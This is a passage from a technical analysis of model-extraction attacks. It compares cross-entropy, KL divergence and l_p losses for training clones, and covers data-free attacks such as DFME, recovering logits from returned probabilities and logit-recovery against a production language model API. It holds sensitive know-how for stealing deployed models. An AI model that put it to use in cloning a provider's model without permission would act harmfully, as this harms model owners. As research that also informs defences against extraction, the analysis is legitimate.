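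Damping may affect language models more, since they give nearly all tokens tiny probabilities. Anshumann and colleagues trained small language models to imitate a larger one and report a language-modelling loss of 2.75 with KL divergence, 5.38 with MSE and infinity with l_1. They do not state whether they computed MSE and l_1 on probabilities or logits, so damping is only a possible explanation. But it is a good reason for attackers on image classifiers to compute l_p distances on recovered logits, as they do.

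### What happens near a match

Suppose the clone's logits differ from the victim's by small gaps δ_i = c_i − v_i, and let δ̄ = Σ_i V_i δ_i be the average gap, weighted by the victim's probabilities. A Taylor expansion of the KL divergence has no constant term and no linear term, because both the loss and its gradient are zero at a perfect match. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ Σ_i V_i (δ_i − δ̄)²

and its derivative for logit j is approximately V_j (δ_j − δ̄). If the gap halves, the gradient halves too and the loss falls to a quarter. This is the vanishing gradient that Truong and colleagues describe, and the description is correct.

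But squared l_2 on logits does the same thing, since its derivative is 2(c_j − v_j). Unlike KL, it does not weight the classes by V_j, though this difference fades at high temperature, where the V_j become nearly equal. The next table gives the length of each gradient at the logits for the clone of the running example, and for clones whose logits are a tenth and a hundredth as far from the victim's.

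| Loss | Full gap | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or KL | 0.057 | 0.0060 | 0.0006 |
| Squared l_2 on probabilities | 0.0057 | 0.0017 | 0.0002 |
| Squared l_2 on logits | 3.22 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| l_2 on logits, with the root | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| l_1 on logits | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| l_1 on probabilities | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The smooth losses in the table, which include cross-entropy and squared l_2, have gradients that go to zero with the gap. The gradients of l_1 and the rarely used unsquared l_2 do not, because these losses have a kink at zero. The vanishing-gradient argument therefore favours these two losses over the others in the table, but does not support l_p distances in general.

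Truong and colleagues took DFME's argument for l_1 from Fang and colleagues, who wrote that KL divergence and MSE both produce decaying gradients once the student has converged on the generated samples, which leads to "a dying minmax game". DFME compares l_1 only with KL, and later papers left out the point about MSE. The soft-label version of *CaBaGe* squares the differences between recovered logits, so it loses the non-decaying gradients for which DFME chose l_1.

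### DFME's hypothesis on input gradients

So far the gradients have been those at the clone's logits. The generator needs a different one, because it changes the image x, and with it the outputs of both models. Truong and colleagues' Hypothesis 1 is about this gradient. It states that as the clone converges to the victim,

‖∇_x KL‖ ≪ ‖∇_x l_1‖

where ∇_x collects the derivatives with respect to the pixels and l_1 is the distance on logits.

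Their justification begins with the l_1 gradient, which is

∇_x l_1 = Σ_i sign(v_i − c_i) (∇_x v_i − ∇_x c_i)

For KL they write the victim's probabilities as V_i = C_i (1 + ε_i), where ε_i goes to zero as the clone improves. They replace log(1 + ε_i) by ε_i and use the fact that each model's probabilities sum to 1 for every image, so that the gradients of those probabilities sum to zero. This leaves

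∇_x KL ≈ Σ_i ε_i (∇_x V_i − ∇_x C_i)

Truong and colleagues then go from probabilities back to logits through the matrix of softmax derivatives, which becomes the same for both models in the limit and cannot lengthen a vector. For each class, the KL gradient then has a shrinking number ε_i where the l_1 gradient has +1 or −1, so they expect the KL gradient to be much smaller. They concede that a rigorous proof would need more assumptions about the data or about how the clone converges.

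The printed derivation incorrectly multiplies the logit gradients of each single class by the whole K × K softmax matrix, which mixes the classes. The correct coefficient of class j is roughly V_j − C_j. This still goes to zero, so the error does not invalidate the idea. A more serious gap is that the argument compares the two sums term by term. The terms are vectors, and those in the l_1 sum can cancel, so large terms do not guarantee a large total.

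The main weakness is that both gradients contain the factor ∇_x v_i − ∇_x c_i, which measures how differently the two models respond to a change in the image. If the clone comes to match the victim's responses to such changes as well as its outputs, this factor also goes to zero, and so does the l_1 gradient.

Whether that happens depends on how the clone converges. If an image is a single number x and the two models differ by a · sin(kx) on one logit, then a falls as the clone improves. The slope of the l_1 distance is at most a·k, so with a fixed k it falls as fast as the gap. It stays up only if k grows while a falls, which means the clone's remaining errors get smaller but vary more rapidly with x. Either case is possible, because the attacker trains the clone on output values and not directly on slopes, so the slopes may well converge more slowly.

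With k fixed, the KL gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to a² and the l_1 gradient roughly in proportion to a. The ratio of the KL gradient to the l_1 gradient goes to zero, so Hypothesis 1 holds, but both gradients vanish. The hypothesis concerns only their relative size, so it does not support the paper's stronger claim that l_1 "does not suffer from the vanishing gradients issue". Truong and colleagues' own measurements show the l_1 gradient shrinking too, though more slowly.

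In their version of the argument, Fang and colleagues claim that the generator's gradient is stable, but the formula they give is for the wrong network, the student. They differentiate |C_i − V_i| with respect to the student's weights and get the sign of the difference times the gradient of the student's output. The second factor doesn't contain the difference between the two models, so the models' convergence doesn't make it shrink.

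### Why a small gradient matters to the generator and not to the clone

The clone is trained to minimize the loss, and for a smooth loss, a gradient near zero normally means the minimum is close. The generator is trained to increase the loss. Once the clone has learned the current images, the generator has to find new ones on which the models differ, starting from where the loss is close to its minimum. The gradient of KL divergence or a squared distance is near zero there. The l_1 distance has a V-shaped minimum, so it still provides a gradient unless the two models' outputs also change in the same way when the image changes.

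Still, small gradients need not stop the generator from learning. Fang and colleagues and Truong and colleagues both trained it with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size and so undoes much of any uniform shrinkage. But an attacker also has to estimate the gradient, which DFME does from the difference between the losses at two points 0.001 apart. When both losses are almost zero, rounding errors in the probabilities can swamp that difference, and Adam then magnifies the noise along with the signal. This could explain trouble with KL in DFME, but not in the work of Fang and colleagues, who could compute the teacher's gradients exactly and still preferred MAE.

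Large gradients can also cause problems. Fang and colleagues warn that a generator that maximizes l_1 may produce abnormal images on which teacher and student differ greatly. For image segmentation, they replace the generator's loss with −log(l_1 + 1), with l_1 averaged over the outputs, so that its gradient shrinks as the disagreement grows.

Attacks that train two clones avoid the estimate, and here l_p distances have a different advantage. In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) train the generator to increase the distance between clones C¹ and C², and justify it by the triangle inequality:

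‖C¹ − C²‖ ≤ ‖C¹ − V‖ + ‖C² − V‖

For every l_p distance with p of 1 or more, at least one of the two clones must be at least half as far from the victim as the clones are from each other. This fails for KL divergence. With a victim at (0.25, 0.75) and clones at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), the KL divergence between the clones is 0.51, while their divergences from the victim are 0.13 and 0.09. Squared l_2 can also fail, so here too it behaves like KL rather than l_1. The inequality is relevant only to the generator's loss. For the clones, Beetham and colleagues use l_1 with soft labels, citing DFME's results, and cross-entropy with hard labels.

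The l_1 gradient does not shrink as the clone's logits approach the target's, so training with a fixed step size can keep overshooting. Suppose a logit is 0.03 too high and the attacker could adjust it directly with a step size of 0.1. Under l_1, the first step leaves it 0.07 too low, the second returns it to 0.03 too high, and it alternates between these values indefinitely. Under squared l_2, the same step size multiplies the gap by 0.8 at each step. In a real network, the gradient signs from different images partly cancel, which reduces the oscillation, but l_1 still needs a step size that decreases during training for the clone to converge.

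The data-free papers decrease the step size during training. Truong and colleagues start the clone's step size at 0.1 and multiply it by 0.3 after 10%, 30% and 50% of training, which leaves 0.0027 for the second half. On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues divide theirs by ten after 100 epochs and again after 200, out of 500. Such schedules are common with any loss, so needing one is not a particular drawback of l_1. But a constant step size would put l_1 at a disadvantage.

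### Where each loss has its minimum

If the victim returns exact probabilities and the clone is flexible enough to reproduce them, the choice of loss does not affect the ideal solution. Cross-entropy is lowest, and every distance is zero, when C = V on each input. The same holds for logits once both models' logits are centred. The losses can then differ only in how quickly and reliably training reaches that solution.

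When a clone is too simple to match the victim, its loss affects how it approximates the victim. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of two. With KL divergence, the fitted curve spread out to cover both and put much of its probability in the empty space between them. With total variation, which is half the l_1 distance on probabilities, the curve fitted the larger one and ignored the smaller.

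The gradients explain this. When the model gives a sample a very low probability, the derivative of KL with respect to that probability is huge, so the model has to cover everything it sees. Ji and colleagues regard this as a fault because text collections contain bad examples, but an attacker wants to copy the rare outputs too.

Random labels separate the losses even when the clone has unlimited capacity, as the example of a victim choosing between two tokens has already shown. Suppose now that the victim draws one of three classes with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). For cross-entropy, the derivative at logit j is C_j − 1 when class j comes up and C_j when it does not. Its average is

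p_j (C_j − 1) + (1 − p_j) C_j = C_j − p_j

This is zero for all classes only when C = p, so the clone learns the full distribution from labels alone.

With three classes, the average l_1 distance becomes

2 (1 − Σ_i p_i C_i)

The sum is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the clone's probabilities as weights, so it cannot exceed 0.6. It reaches 0.6 only when all the weight is on class 1. The minimum is therefore at (1, 0, 0).

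The average squared l_2 loss on probabilities is Σ_i (C_i − p_i)² plus a constant, so its minimum is again at p. The table compares the two candidate solutions.

| Average loss over drawn labels | Clone (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Clone (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | Infinite |
| Squared l_2 on probabilities | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| l_1 on probabilities | 1.08 | 0.80 |

Wilton and Ye prove that, for any number of classes, cross-entropy and MSE are minimised at the observed class frequencies, and MAE at the single most frequent class. A loss is strictly proper if the true distribution is always its only minimum. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, show that a loss like l_1 on hard labels can never be strictly proper. The l_1 losses for all K possible labels add up to 2(K − 1), whatever the clone outputs. If all labels are equally likely,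 every output therefore has the same average loss, and the true distribution is not the only minimum.

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) proposes a family of losses between the two extremes, (1 − C_y^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1. The loss approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0, and at q = 1 it is 1 − C_y, or half the l_1 distance. Setting the average gradient to zero gives a minimum at probabilities proportional to p_i^(1/(1−q)). For q = 0.5 and the same p, these are (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), a sharpened version of the victim's distribution.

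The top class is class 1 under every loss here, so in theory an attacker who measures only accuracy or fidelity could train with l_1 on drawn labels and score just as well. But the clone would lose the other information in the victim's probabilities, such as the victim's confidence and its second most likely class.

The same analysis covers a provider that deliberately falsifies some labels. If it replaces the true label with a random other one with probability w, Olmin and Lindsten's formula for the label distribution that the attacker sees is

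(1 − wK / (K − 1)) p_i + w / (K − 1)

With three classes, w = 0.2 and original probabilities of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the attacker sees labels in the proportions (0.73, 0.16, 0.11). A clone trained with cross-entropy learns these flattened probabilities, whereas the l_1 loss is still minimised at (1, 0, 0). The classes keep their order as long as w is below (K − 1)/K, so both losses preserve the top class, but neither recovers the original probabilities. These results assume unlimited data. Olmin and Lindsten found that in practice networks trained with robust losses also overfit to wrong labels.

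If the victim always returns its top class, the label for a given input is not random, and both losses are lowest at that label. Cross-entropy can only approach this minimum, because C_y − 1 never reaches zero for finite logits. The two losses can still favour different solutions near the border between two classes, if the clone cannot distinguish similar images that the victim labels differently. The clone is then in effect trained on a mixture of labels for a single input.

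### Sampled labels and the full gradient

The averaging argument for cross-entropy holds at every stage of training, not just at the minimum. On average, the gradient from a label drawn from the victim's probabilities V is C_j − V_j, which is exactly the gradient that the attacker would get from the soft label. Suppose the victim's probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the clone currently answers (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The soft-label gradient is (−0.1, 0, 0.1). The three possible labels give:

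| Label drawn | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.6 | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Class 2 | 0.3 | (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) |
| Class 3 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) |

Weighted by their probabilities, the gradients average to (−0.1, 0, 0.1), so drawn labels give an unbiased estimate of the full cross-entropy gradient. That gradient is linear in the victim's probabilities, so the errors from replacing them with a drawn label average out. Squared l_2 on probabilities has the same property.

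Averaging over drawn labels does not give the true l_1 loss or gradient, because the absolute value and the sign are not linear. Ji and colleagues prove that the average total variation from drawn labels is only an upper bound on the true one. In the example with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a clone that matches the victim perfectly has a true total variation of zero, but the average over drawn labels is 0.54. The average l_1 gradient at the logits is (−0.17, 0.10, 0.07), which pushes the clone away from the correct probabilities and towards class 1. Distances on logits cannot be computed from drawn labels, or from any other hard labels. An attacker could repeat the query and take logarithms of the observed frequencies, but a class with probability 0.1 is missing from ten draws about 35% of the time, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

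An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. In the example above, the soft-label gradient has a length of 0.14, but the gradient from a single label typically differs from it by 0.73. The attacker would need to average about 27 labels for this one input to bring the typical error down to 0.14. In practice, averaging over many different inputs also removes some of this noise.

Anshumann and colleagues measured how well sampling works in a language model with 300 million parameters. They drew about 50 tokens per position from the teacher's distribution, which gave 12 distinct tokens on average. For one large batch, the angle between the resulting gradient and the gradient from the full distribution was 4 degrees. Training on the 12 most likely tokens, with the rest set to zero, gave an angle of 58 degrees, and even the top 300 tokens gave 30 degrees. An attacker who buys generated text gets one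 draw per position instead of 50, so the gradient is noisier, but its average is still the gradient from the full soft label.

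## What the victim's probabilities reveal, and how much of it each loss uses

Whatever the loss, an attacker can learn no more about a victim than its answers reveal. If two different victims gave identical answers to all of the attacker's queries, the attacker would train the same clone of both. The loss only determines how strongly each part of an answer shapes the clone.

A soft label carries more information than a hard label. With ten classes, a hard label carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. A soft label gives ten probabilities, nine of them independent because they must sum to 1. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, also says that probabilities and logits carry more information per query than hard labels, although attacks that use only labels can still succeed with more queries.

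For simple victims, this information can make training unnecessary. Suppose the victim's logits are linear in the input, so that v_i = w_i · x + b_i. Then

log V_i − log V_j = (w_i − w_j) · x + (b_i − b_j)

The attacker knows the left side, so each answer provides K − 1 linear equations in the unknown weights. If an input consists of d numbers, d + 1 suitably varied inputs determine all the differences between the classes' weights, which in turn determine every probability. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that many deployed services leaked enough information, for instance through confidence values, for attackers to extract linear models and decision trees efficiently. There are no such simple equations for a deep network's weights, so the attacker has to approximate the network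 by training, and the choice of loss starts to matter.

### Recovering the logits

The logarithm is still useful when the victim is a deep network, because

log V_i = v_i − log Σ_j exp(v_j)

and the last term, which is the same for every class, is the one constant per input that the probabilities leave open. Truong and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean over the classes. Writing v̄ for the mean of the true logits, the result is

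ṽ_i = log V_i − (1/K) Σ_j log V_j = v_i − v̄

The logarithms of the probabilities in the running example, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), are −0.105, −2.408 and −4.605. Subtracting their mean, −2.373, gives the logits (2.27, −0.04, −2.23) used earlier.

The formula also gives the error of the method. Every recovered logit is off by v̄, so the recovery is accurate if the true logits average near zero. Truong and colleagues checked this on three architectures, where the true logits have a magnitude of about 1:

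| Victim | Mean of true logits | Error with mean correction | Error of plain log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34-8x | −1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.98 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.88 |
| VGG-16 | 1.97 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.97 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.93 |

For ResNet and VGG the error equals the size of the mean, as the formula predicts, and for DenseNet the two agree within the reported uncertainty of 0.23 × 10⁻⁵.

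Without the correction, the error is log Σ_j exp(v_j), which is 2.37 in the running example and close to the top logit whenever the victim is confident. It varies from image to image and doesn't affect the victim's predictions, but a clone trained on plain log-probabilities still has to learn it. Truong and colleagues found that such clones were much less accurate.

Some language-model interfaces return log-probabilities for only a few tokens but let the user add a bias b_j to the logit of any token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how to recover logits from these. If the interface returns the log-probability a_i for token i, then

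Σ_j exp(v_j) exp(b_j) = exp(v_i) exp(b_i − a_i)

This equation is linear in the unknown values exp(v_j), so queries with enough different biases produce a system that the attacker can solve. Multiplying all the unknowns by the same factor gives another solution, so for language models too, the attacker can recover the logits only up to a common additive constant.

### Why trained logits average near zero

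The near-zero mean comes from how owners train classifiers. As *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) explains, softmax ignores a shift common to all logits. A classifier's last layer multiplies each feature by one weight per class, so adding the same number to all of a feature's weights shifts every logit equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The gradients for these weights must therefore sum to zero, and gradient descent alone keeps the sum of the weights at its initial value.

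Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so it shrinks this sum too, and no gradient restores it. With common settings for image classifiers (a step size of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9), the sum falls by a factor of roughly 20,000 in 20,000 steps, or about 100 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 256. Once the sums are near zero for every feature and for the bias, the logits average near zero on every image.

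The victim's logits can have a non-zero mean for several reasons. Without weight decay, the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes keeps its random initial value. The Adam optimizer rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the updates need not sum to zero over the classes. Many language models share weights between the last layer and the input embeddings, and the gradients from the input side do not sum to zero over the vocabulary. Some implementations of logistic regression fix one class's logit at zero, which generally makes the mean non-zero. Truong and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the errors may not be as small in these cases.

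But a failure would do the attacker little harm. The recovered logits would be wrong by one constant per input, and the probabilities computed from them would still be exact. They would also remain easy targets for a clone. Writing h for the features that enter the last layer, W_i and b_i for the weights and bias of class i, and W̄ and b̄ for their means over the classes,

v_i − v̄ = (W_i − W̄) · h + (b_i − b̄)

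A clone with the victim's architecture can therefore produce the centred logits exactly, by using centred weights in its last layer. An ordinary last layer cannot produce plain log-probabilities exactly, because log Σ_j exp(v_j) is not linear in the features. The near-zero mean explains why Truong and colleagues measured such small errors, but centred logits would be good targets even if the mean were not near zero.

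### How each loss weights the classes

Cross-entropy and the distances on logits give very different weights to the parts of an answer. Let δ_i = c_i − v_i again be the clone's error on logit i. For two classes i and j, δ_i − δ_j is the error in the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and the squared l_2 distance on centred logits is a sum of these errors over all pairs:

(1/K) Σ_{i<j} (δ_i − δ_j)²

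Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, point out that its square root is the Aitchison distance, which statisticians use to compare proportions. The approximation for KL divergence near a match, from the previous section, can take the same form:

KL ≈ ½ Σ_{i<j} V_i V_j (δ_i − δ_j)²

Both losses therefore add up the same errors. The logit distance weights all pairs equally, whereas KL weights each pair by the product of its probabilities. For the answer (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the pairs have these shares of the total weight:

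| Pair of classes | KL, T = 1 | KL, T = 2 | KL, T = 20 | Squared l_2 on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 89% | 70% | 37% | 33% |
| 1 and 3 | 10% | 23% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 and 3 | 1% | 7% | 30% | 33% |

A high temperature makes KL weight the pairs almost as evenly as the logit distance does. An attacker can apply it without the victim's logits by raising each returned probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results.

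The weights determine how well the clone copies relations between classes. Suppose the three classes are "dog", "wolf" and "truck", and the victim is given a photograph of a dog. It assigns "wolf" nine times the probability of "truck", but at T = 1 this ratio has only 1% of the weight in KL. The clone can still learn how wolves differ from trucks, but mostly from other images on which the victim gives one of those classes a substantial probability. An attacker with narrow surrogate data may have few such images, and then a logit distance or a high temperature should help more.

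The drawback of equal weights grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and one likely class, 99.8% of all pairs consist of two unlikely classes. A clone trained with squared l_2 on logits therefore uses much of its capacity to match the victim's relative probabilities for unlikely labels, such as "truck" and "teapot" for an image of a dog. This is useful if the small probabilities reflect what the victim has learned, but if they are mostly noise on images unlike the victim's training data, a clone of limited capacity fits the noise at the expense of the likely classes. Rounding also distorts the logarithms of small probabilities more than those of large ones. An error of 0.001 changes the logarithm of 0.01 by about 0.1 but that of 0.90 by only about 0.001.

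### What a small loss guarantees

A clone with accurate logits always has accurate probabilities. Suppose every logit of the clone is within ε of the victim's. Each term exp(c_j) is then between e^(−ε) and e^ε times exp(v_j), and the same holds for their sums, so the logarithms of the two softmax denominators differ by at most ε. Since log V_i is the logit minus the log of the denominator, log V_i and log C_i differ by at most 2ε. KL divergence is an average of these differences, so

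KL ≤ 2ε

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random variables, tightens this limit to ε²/2. For ε = 0.1, the limit falls from 0.2 to 0.005. Nielsen and colleagues similarly prove that the KL divergence is at most half the squared l_2 distance between centred logits.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small logit error. Suppose the victim gives a rare class a probability of 0.0001, and the clone gives it a thousandth of that and scales the other classes up to compensate. The clone's logit for the rare class is then off by log 1000, or 6.9, relative to all the others, but the KL divergence is only 0.0006. If the victim's probability is 0.000001 and the clone is again too low by a factor of 1,000, the KL divergence is about 0.000006 and the logit error is still 6.9. As the victim's probability for the class shrinks further, the KL divergence approaches zero while the logit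 error stays the same.

If the clone instead overestimates the class by a factor of 1,000, from 0.0001 to 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.10, nearly 180 times as large as for the underestimate, although the logit error is the same size. The KL divergence's asymmetry makes sense for fidelity, because a rare class only changes the clone's answer if the clone overestimates it.

Nielsen and colleagues show what it would take to control logits through KL. If both models give every class at least a probability τ, with τ below 1/3, then

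squared l_2 on logits ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

For τ = 0.01 the factor is about 8,500, so the KL divergence would have to be below 0.00012 to guarantee a squared distance below 1. With K classes, τ cannot exceed 1/K, so for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the factor is at least 53 million. Nielsen and colleagues consider the bound too weak to be useful in practice, and prove that its dependence on τ is close to the best possible.

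What a small KL divergence does control is the distance on probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

Σ_i |V_i − C_i| ≤ √(2 KL)

In the running example, each clone has a KL divergence of 0.037 from the victim, so its l_1 distance from the victim can be at most 0.27. The actual distances are 0.08 and 0.20.

This links KL divergence to fidelity. Let m be the victim's margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities. The clone can prefer another class only if the l_1 distance is at least m, so the two models agree on the top class whenever the KL divergence is below m²/2. For the victim's answer (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), that threshold is 0.33. Across a set of queries, the share where the victim's margin is at least m but the clone disagrees is at most 2/m² times the average KL divergence. With an average of 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, it is at most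 8%. Low KL divergence therefore limits disagreement where the victim is confident, at least on inputs like the queries. It guarantees little near the border between two classes, or about the order of the unlikely classes.

The rare classes also matter to an attacker who wants to copy the victim's internal representations. If two models give identical probabilities on all inputs, have more classes than dimensions in the last hidden layer (as language models usually do), and have varied enough representations, then those representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still have very different representations. The paper also reports CIFAR-10 classifiers that perform similarly well but have dissimilar representations.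 Such models can differ greatly on classes with almost no probability, where differences add little to the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small l_2 distance between logits, by contrast, does imply similar representations.

### Soft labels that leak held-out knowledge

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) test whether small probabilities contain anything worth copying, using experiments where a student has little else to learn from. They generate random inputs, assign each a random class, and train a teacher until it has memorized all of them. These data have no pattern, so no model can predict the class of an unseen input better than by guessing. They then train a student on the teacher's soft labels for part of the data and test it on the rest, which only the teacher has seen.

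In an example with two-dimensional inputs and three classes, the student trained on 60% of the data. With hard labels it got about 30% of the held-out inputs right, roughly what guessing would give. With soft labels it got about 50%. With 20 classes, it got about 6% with hard labels and 66% with soft labels.

The student succeeds because the teacher's weights depend on everything it memorized, and soft labels on some inputs contain information about those weights. In two-class logistic regression, the teacher has d weights, and the student solves for them from the teacher's logits by least squares. Behrens and Zdeborová used 1,600 weights and gave the student 80% of the data. Its accuracy on the held-out inputs reached 99% when it had about 1,610 examples, which is almost exactly one equation per weight.

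In the experiments with more classes, the students trained with cross-entropy on soft labels at a raised temperature, often 20. A student can therefore learn this information with cross-entropy too. No experiment compares cross-entropy with an l_p distance on the same task, but the two might well perform similarly, since KL at T = 20 weights pairs of classes almost as evenly as squared l_2 on logits does.

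Behrens and Zdeborová also tested which entries of the soft labels carry the information. Their networks had 500 hidden neurons and 100 classes, and the student trained on 70% of the data at T = 20.

- Setting the smallest entry of every soft label to zero was already enough to do serious damage in cases where the student would otherwise have learned the teacher's function. Zeroing the smallest 10 or 50 entries lowered held-out accuracy further.
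- Zeroing one class's entry in the soft labels of all the other classes badly hurt the student's accuracy on that class and barely affected the rest.
- Removing all training inputs of one class, but keeping its entries in the other classes' soft labels, left accuracy on that class high.

In the last result, the student learned to recognize a class without seeing any examples of it, using only the probabilities that the teacher gave that class on other inputs. This is direct evidence that relations between classes can be worth copying.

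The results with zeroed entries are harder to interpret, because a zero both removes information and gives the clone a wrong target. At T = 20, even a logit gap of 20 makes one probability only 2.7 times the other, so the smallest of 100 entries may still be around 0.005. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that the common practice of keeping only the largest entries may prevent this kind of transfer. But some of the damage may come from the false zeros, which an attacker can avoid by merging the missing classes.

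Their students also trained on the teacher's own inputs and mostly had its architecture, advantages that attackers lack, and the data were synthetic. The most realistic test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned to memorize 6,000 random number sequences in 1,000 classes. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the held-out ones correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The paper gives the teacher's own accuracy only as the placeholder "XX%", so it is unclear how much there was to recover.

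Using more of the victim's probabilities does not always make the clone more accurate. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113 and stopped some teachers after they had memorized their examples but before they had learned the rule. At T = 10, students given enough data copied these teachers closely. They reproduced the teachers' memorized answers even for sums the students had never seen, and did as badly as the teachers on sums new to both. At T = 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard, the results no longer depended on which teacher supplied the labels, and students with enough data learned to add. The high temperature improved fidelity but reduced accuracy. An attacker would probably gain less accuracy from hard labels than these students did, because the teacher's top class was correct on all their training examples, while a victim makes mistakes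 on some of the attacker's queries.

### Measuring the extracted information

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, propose a stricter goal than accuracy or fidelity, which they call distributional equivalence. A clone meets it if, for any distribution of queries, the pairs of query and predicted label have the same joint distribution for both models. Since both models receive the same queries, the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is the average over the queries of

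KL(V(x) ‖ C(x))

This is the loss that an attacker minimizes when training with cross-entropy on soft labels, so for this goal cross-entropy is the natural choice.

Karmakar and Basu define a second goal, maximizing the mutual information between the two models' predictions, and derive bounds for both goals. The KL divergence equals the clone's cross-entropy loss minus the victim's entropy, but their printed bound on it subtracts the clone's entropy instead, which can't be right in general. If the victim is certain of class 1 and the clone answers (0.6, 0.4), the loss is 0.51 and the clone's entropy is 0.67, so the bound is negative, but a KL divergence never is.

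With the victim's entropy, cross-entropy does have a useful meaning in terms of information. Let Y be the victim's label on a random query and H(Y) its entropy over all queries. A standard bound then states that

information about Y in the query ≥ H(Y) − average cross-entropy of the clone

For ten equally frequent classes, the entropy of the victim's labels, H(Y), is 2.30 nats. If the clone has an average cross-entropy of 0.5 nats on fresh queries, it has captured at least 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, about each label. No l_p distance converts to bits this directly. *CREDIT* (2026), which proposes a way for owners to prove that a model is a stolen copy, notes that mutual information itself cannot be computed directly for neural networks because their inputs and outputs generally lack a well-defined distribution.

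Marich, the attack that Karmakar and Basu built on these ideas, uses hard labels and cross-entropy. What is new is how it selects queries from public data. In each round it picks inputs on which the clone is most uncertain, narrows them down to a diverse subset, and keeps those most similar to earlier queries on which the clone had a high loss. With the same number of queries, its clones had a KL divergence from the victim two to four times lower than clones from rival selection methods. When Marich used 8,429 ImageNet photographs to attack a CIFAR-10 victim with 91.8% accuracy, its clone reached 56.1% accuracy, while the best rival reached 41% or 42% (the paper has both figures). The loss cannot explain the gap, because every method trained its clone on labels.

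Karmakar and Basu also test how informative their clones are by using them for membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether an input was in the victim's training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack was 93.6% accurate with the victim, 90.4% with Marich's clone and 90.1% with the best rival's, although the rival's clone was a much poorer classifier. The members in this test were photographs of animals and vehicles, while the non-members were handwritten letters. A model can separate these without retaining any trace of individual training images, so the high scores are weak evidence of what the clones took from the victim.

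Any measure on the full output favours clones trained with a matching loss. Average KL divergence favours cross-entropy. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* measures fidelity by R², the share of variation in the victim's outputs that the clone reproduces. R² depends on squared differences, so it favours squared l_2. A third measure, transferability, has no such preference. Oliynyk and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool the clone) that also fool the victim. It could reveal differences that accuracy and fidelity miss, because an adversarial example depends on how a model's outputs change between classes, not only on which class ranks first.

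## Ablations inside data-free attacks

An ablation changes one component of a method, keeps the rest, and compares the results. Ablations give the most direct evidence about the clone's loss because the architectures, the victim and the query budget can all stay the same. Four papers on data-free methods report such an ablation, and in each of them an l_1 distance beat KL divergence. In the three papers that give numbers, the gap ranges from 2.8 to 12.7 points of accuracy, and their explanations for it differ.

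### Distillation with full access to the teacher

The earliest comparison comes from distillation, not an attack. Fang and colleagues used only generated images to train a ResNet-18 student to imitate a ResNet-34 teacher that was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. (ResNets are a standard family of image classifiers, and the number is the layer count.) They could compute the teacher's gradients exactly, so the generator's updates contained no estimation error. They tried four losses: MAE, MSE, KL divergence, and the sum of MSE and MAE. MAE gave the best student, which they attribute to the stable gradient it provides for the generator. They published only accuracy curves over training, without final figures, so the comparison ranks the losses but doesn't establish the size of the gaps.

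The generator's loss in this method is the negative of the student's, so changing the loss changes the training of both networks. The experiment therefore does not show whether MAE helped the student learn or helped the generator find useful images. DFME adopted the same loss and has the same problem.

With MAE, the student averaged 93.3% over five runs, which differed by less than a tenth of a point. That is about five points more than DFME later achieved as an attack with the same two architectures and an equally accurate victim. Part of the difference arises because DFME attacks from outside, so it has to estimate gradients and recover logits. Another part arises because Fang and colleagues used the highest accuracy from each run, which an attacker without test data cannot identify. Their student also had more data to learn from. At the recommended five student updates per generator update,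 the teacher processes about 38 million images, nearly twice DFME's query budget on CIFAR-10.

### DFME with three losses

Truong and colleagues ran DFME with three losses, each time using a ResNet-18 clone against a ResNet-34 victim. They allowed 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 2 million on SVHN.

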